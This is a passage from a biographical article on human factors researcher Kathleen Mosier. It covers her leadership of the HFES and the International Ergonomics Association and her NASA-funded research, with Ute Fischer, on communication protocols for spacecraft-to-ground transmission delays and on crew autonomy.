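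Mutual monitoring may be the hardest requirement to meet. The automatic checklist that Degani and Palmer studied had already raised the concern that pilots would stop making their own checks. A machine that adapts to the situation could make this worse, because the better it selects the information a crew needs, the less reason the crew will have to look for anything it has left out.

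## Society presidencies and research on space crews, 2009 to 2026

### Offices in professional societies

Mosier was president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society from 2009 to 2010, while she was working on NextGen. The society, the main American professional body in the field, publishes the journal *Human Factors* and holds the annual meeting where she had presented the checklist study in 1992. Mosier also lists two periods on its executive council, from 2004 to 2007 and from 2008 to 2011. According to IETI, she was president of the Association for Aviation Psychology from 1996 to 2000. IETI also says she served on the editorial boards of *Human Factors* and the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, and as an associate editor of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

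From 2018 to 2021 Mosier was the 20th president of the International Ergonomics Association (IEA), a worldwide federation of human factors societies. The IEA holds a congress every three years, defines the core competencies of practitioners, endorses certification programmes and represents the field at United Nations agencies. IETI still describes her as the IEA's president, but José Orlando Gomes succeeded her in 2021.

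In her preface to the International Ergonomics Association's 2019 history of itself, Mosier wrote that automation had "taken over many human tasks and activities" since 1985. She thought the spread of computers had increased the need for cognitive human factors, the branch that deals with perception, reasoning and decisions. The association had grown from 18 member societies in 1991 to 52 in 2018. It had made less progress in standardizing education than in defining what a certified practitioner should know, which Mosier blamed largely on the number of disciplines the field draws on. She mentions artificial intelligence in neither the preface nor her presidential address, and has no known public statements on the subject.

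The address opens the International Ergonomics Association's *IEA Triennial Report 2018-2021*. Mosier organized it around seven policies that her predecessor, Yushi Fujita, had developed, and devoted much of it to the IEA's work with outside organizations. The IEA drafted guidelines for the International Labour Organization on designing and managing work systems, and the ILO then asked for a further report as the basis for an international convention. The IEA also wrote the human factors sections of the World Health Organization's plan for patient safety. In 2019 a Latin American insurance company sponsored an executive committee meeting, and in return the committee members gave talks to its employees in several Colombian cities. Mosier left her successors the problems of setting common standards for degree programmes and getting each region to accept the others' certificates.

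The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the later part of her term. The IEA collected its members' advice on protective equipment, ventilators and working from home, and moved its own meetings online. The 2020 council meeting had higher attendance than most in-person ones, and some societies' representatives could attend for the first time. The 2021 congress, planned for Vancouver, also moved online. It drew more than 1,200 participants, according to *Human factors and ergonomics in an interconnected world*, the introduction to a journal issue of congress papers that Mosier co-edited. She considered virtual meetings a cost-effective addition that could "never completely replace" meeting in person.

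After leaving office, Mosier gave a keynote address at the 31st International Congress of Ergonomics in Mexicali, Mexico. The International Ergonomics Association's *IEA NewsBriefs March 2025* (2025) reports the address but does not give its topic. She and the current president, Andrew Thatcher, also answered young ergonomists' questions about the role of human factors in business.

### How a delay disrupts a conversation

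Mosier and Ute Fischer, her co-author on the NextGen research, began studying communication between spacecraft and the ground in about 2012, several years before the pandemic moved the IEA online.

During NASA missions, the crew and Mission Control are in almost constant live contact. Live contact would be impossible on a flight to Mars because of transmission delay, the time a message takes to travel between a spacecraft and the ground. Braided Communications' *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit* (2023) puts the one-way delay caused by distance at about 1.3 seconds for the Moon and between about 3.5 and 22 minutes for Mars. A Mars crew would still need help from Earth. *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation, Coordination* (Landon, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022), a NASA review of research on crew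 teamwork, cites a comparison in which Mission Control had 660 years of combined experience and a four-person crew had 91.

In an invented example, a life-support unit is failing and messages take five minutes each way. At 10:00 an astronaut asks Mission Control whether to close a valve, and at 10:04 she asks whether to switch on a backup fan. The controllers hear the first question at 10:05 and at 10:07 answer "Yes, go ahead", which reaches her at 10:12. They hear the second question at 10:09 and a minute later answer "No, leave it", which reaches her at 10:15. If she takes the "yes" to be about the fan, her latest question, and the "no" to be about the valve, she switches on the fan and leaves the valve open, the opposite of what the controllers wanted. Even if she reports her actions at 10:15, no correction can reach her before 10:25.

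She could have avoided the mistake by noting when she sent each question. An answer to the 10:04 question could not arrive before 10:14, so the "yes" at 10:12 had to be about the valve.

In side-by-side offices at San Francisco State, Mosier's students played an astronaut returning from Mars and an engineer on Earth. They had to deal with a life-support failure while cataloguing asteroid samples and recording readings every five minutes. They did two 90-minute simulations, one in which messages took five minutes each way and one without a delay. Mosier told San Francisco State University that participants knew a reply would take ten minutes but did not keep track of when they had sent a message. After about six minutes, they would start to wonder whether it had arrived and send it again, which added to the confusion.

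In a laboratory study that Fischer and Mosier published in 2014, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures when communication was delayed, mainly when they communicated by voice. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research in Preparation for Missions*, a 2025 review by Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, also notes that teams without a delay may have been more likely to make incorrect repairs. Perhaps waiting for an answer gave the teams with a delay time to think.

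Trained crews had similar problems in NEEMO, a series of NASA missions in which crews live in an undersea habitat to simulate spaceflight. Braided Communications quotes one crew member as saying that people had mistaken a reply to one question for the answer to a completely different one. The crew discovered this only when they reviewed the recordings and texts afterwards.

### The protocols and their tests

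Mosier and Fischer devised separate protocols for voice and text, along with a training module. In a voice call, the sender begins with a call sign and the topic, gives the time, breaks the message into short pieces and ends with "over". The recipient acknowledges every message, and both sides keep a log. Senders announce important calls in advance and save less urgent ones for a suitable moment. Mosier and Fischer also advised senders to note the earliest time a reply could arrive, and to put all the relevant information into one message, because every follow-up question requires another round trip.

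Call signs and "over" are ordinary radio practice, but either the topic or the time would have shown the astronaut in the example which question the "yes" answered. By 2015 NASA was starting to record sending and reply times automatically in the text system it used for simulations.

In *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, Mosier and Fischer (2023) reported a laboratory experiment and tests in simulated space missions. In the laboratory, 24 teams of three worked remotely by voice or text on simulated life-support failures. Only some teams had training in communication protocols and could consult them. The protocols reduced "information splitting", apparently the spreading of related information over several messages. They also reduced threats to common ground, the shared understanding people need to follow each other. They did not reduce the number of miscommunications.

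That is a mixed result for a method meant to prevent misunderstandings. One possible reason is that labels and times show which message a reply belongs to but cannot clarify an unclear instruction. Landon and colleagues report more favourable results from the same pair's earlier laboratory work, in which elements of the protocols reduced errors and predicted success at the task. The link with success could partly arise because a well-organized team is likely both to follow a protocol and to solve the problem.

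The simulated missions took place in NEEMO and in HERA, a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Crews followed the protocols closely and rated most of their elements highly important. Crew members who had received the training rated their communication with Mission Control about equally effective on days with and without a delay, while untrained crew members rated it considerably lower on days with a delay.

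These ratings show that crews found the protocols usable, but they are weaker evidence that messages got through correctly. The NEEMO crew did not notice how badly their exchanges had gone until they analysed them, and Karasinski and colleagues' interviewees said that participants overestimate how well they can cope with a delay. Mission Control's comments in the 2023 study were also less positive than the trained crews' ratings. Controllers complained that crew members did tasks improperly, did not follow procedures well and needed time-consuming extra help, and that the delay made it harder to assert themselves.

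Grace (2023), in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that research on delay had concentrated on crews and neglected Mission Control. She found that controllers struggled to understand what crews needed and so gave less consistent support, and that crews came to rely on them less. Grace proposed an additional protocol on tone, to keep exchanges effective and respectful. Her criticism applies only partly to Mosier and Fischer, who had collected controllers' views as well as crews'. Their protocols, however, deal mainly with organizing messages.

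Some independent evidence supports labelling. *Future Needs for Science-Driven Geospatial and Temporal Extravehicular Activity Planning and Execution* describes field trials with one-way delays of 5 and 15 minutes, in which participants began putting headers on their text messages although no rule required it. *Collective Attention in Virtual Teams* reports a spaceflight simulation in which delay harmed performance by weakening the team's shared attention, and experience with the task reduced the harm. Crews may therefore need practice at the task as much as rules for communication.

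NASA has adopted the protocols for training in simulations with delayed communication. Mosier and Fischer also suggest them for remote medical teams and disaster response. Few alternatives have had comparable testing. Karasinski and colleagues found only 15 studies relevant to spaceflight that focused on the effects of delay, and only four tested a remedy. Fischer and Mosier wrote five of the 15, including two of the four that tested a remedy. Judith Orasanu co-wrote one of the five.

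It is less clear how well the protocols suit the Moon, where digital processing is expected to add several seconds to the delay. In an experiment by Braided Communications, which sells a communication tool for long delays, pairs of volunteers rated conversations with delays under 10 seconds as less effective than those with delays of about 15 seconds. The company suggests this is because people keep talking normally when the delay is short, and so interrupt each other. Only six pairs completed the experiment. A crew that hardly notices a delay may also see little reason to follow a protocol for it.

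### Crew autonomy and current work

Mosier founded TeamScape LLC, a small company that studies teams in aerospace operations, and is its principal scientist. She and Fischer have also led NASA-funded research on how greater crew autonomy affects the combined space and ground team. A crew that must wait 40 minutes for an answer has to make more decisions itself, and the researchers wanted to know how this affects the crew's relationship with Mission Control.

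They studied this in SIRIUS-19, a simulated mission in Moscow in 2019, and published results the following year. Participants reported that both social cohesion (how well people got on) and task cohesion (their commitment to the shared work) declined during the mission. Controllers felt closer to the crew than the crew felt to them. They also rated their own contribution to the success of the crew's tasks higher than the crew did.

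Landon and colleagues see a danger in this gap, because a crew that undervalues help from the ground may not ask for it when it should. Controllers who overrate their contribution may also be slow to notice that the crew has stopped asking.

The delay may not have been the main cause. Karasinski and colleagues reported that it had little effect on the crew's sense of cohesion, which may instead have declined as the mission went on, especially after the halfway point. If so, better messages alone would not keep the two groups together. Former participants and researchers told Karasinski's team that relationships formed before a mission helped throughout it, which suggests that crews and controllers should train together. But SIRIUS-19 was a single mission, and its crew's relations with controllers may not be typical.

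Other researchers are asking who should be in charge when Mission Control cannot respond in time. *Leading Autonomous Component Teams in Multiteam Systems* draws on 31 interviews with NASA experts and argues that authority should move between teams as circumstances change. Such shifts could be difficult. Landon and colleagues cite research in which crews found gaining autonomy easier than giving it up, and found switching to or from work with Mission Control the hardest change.
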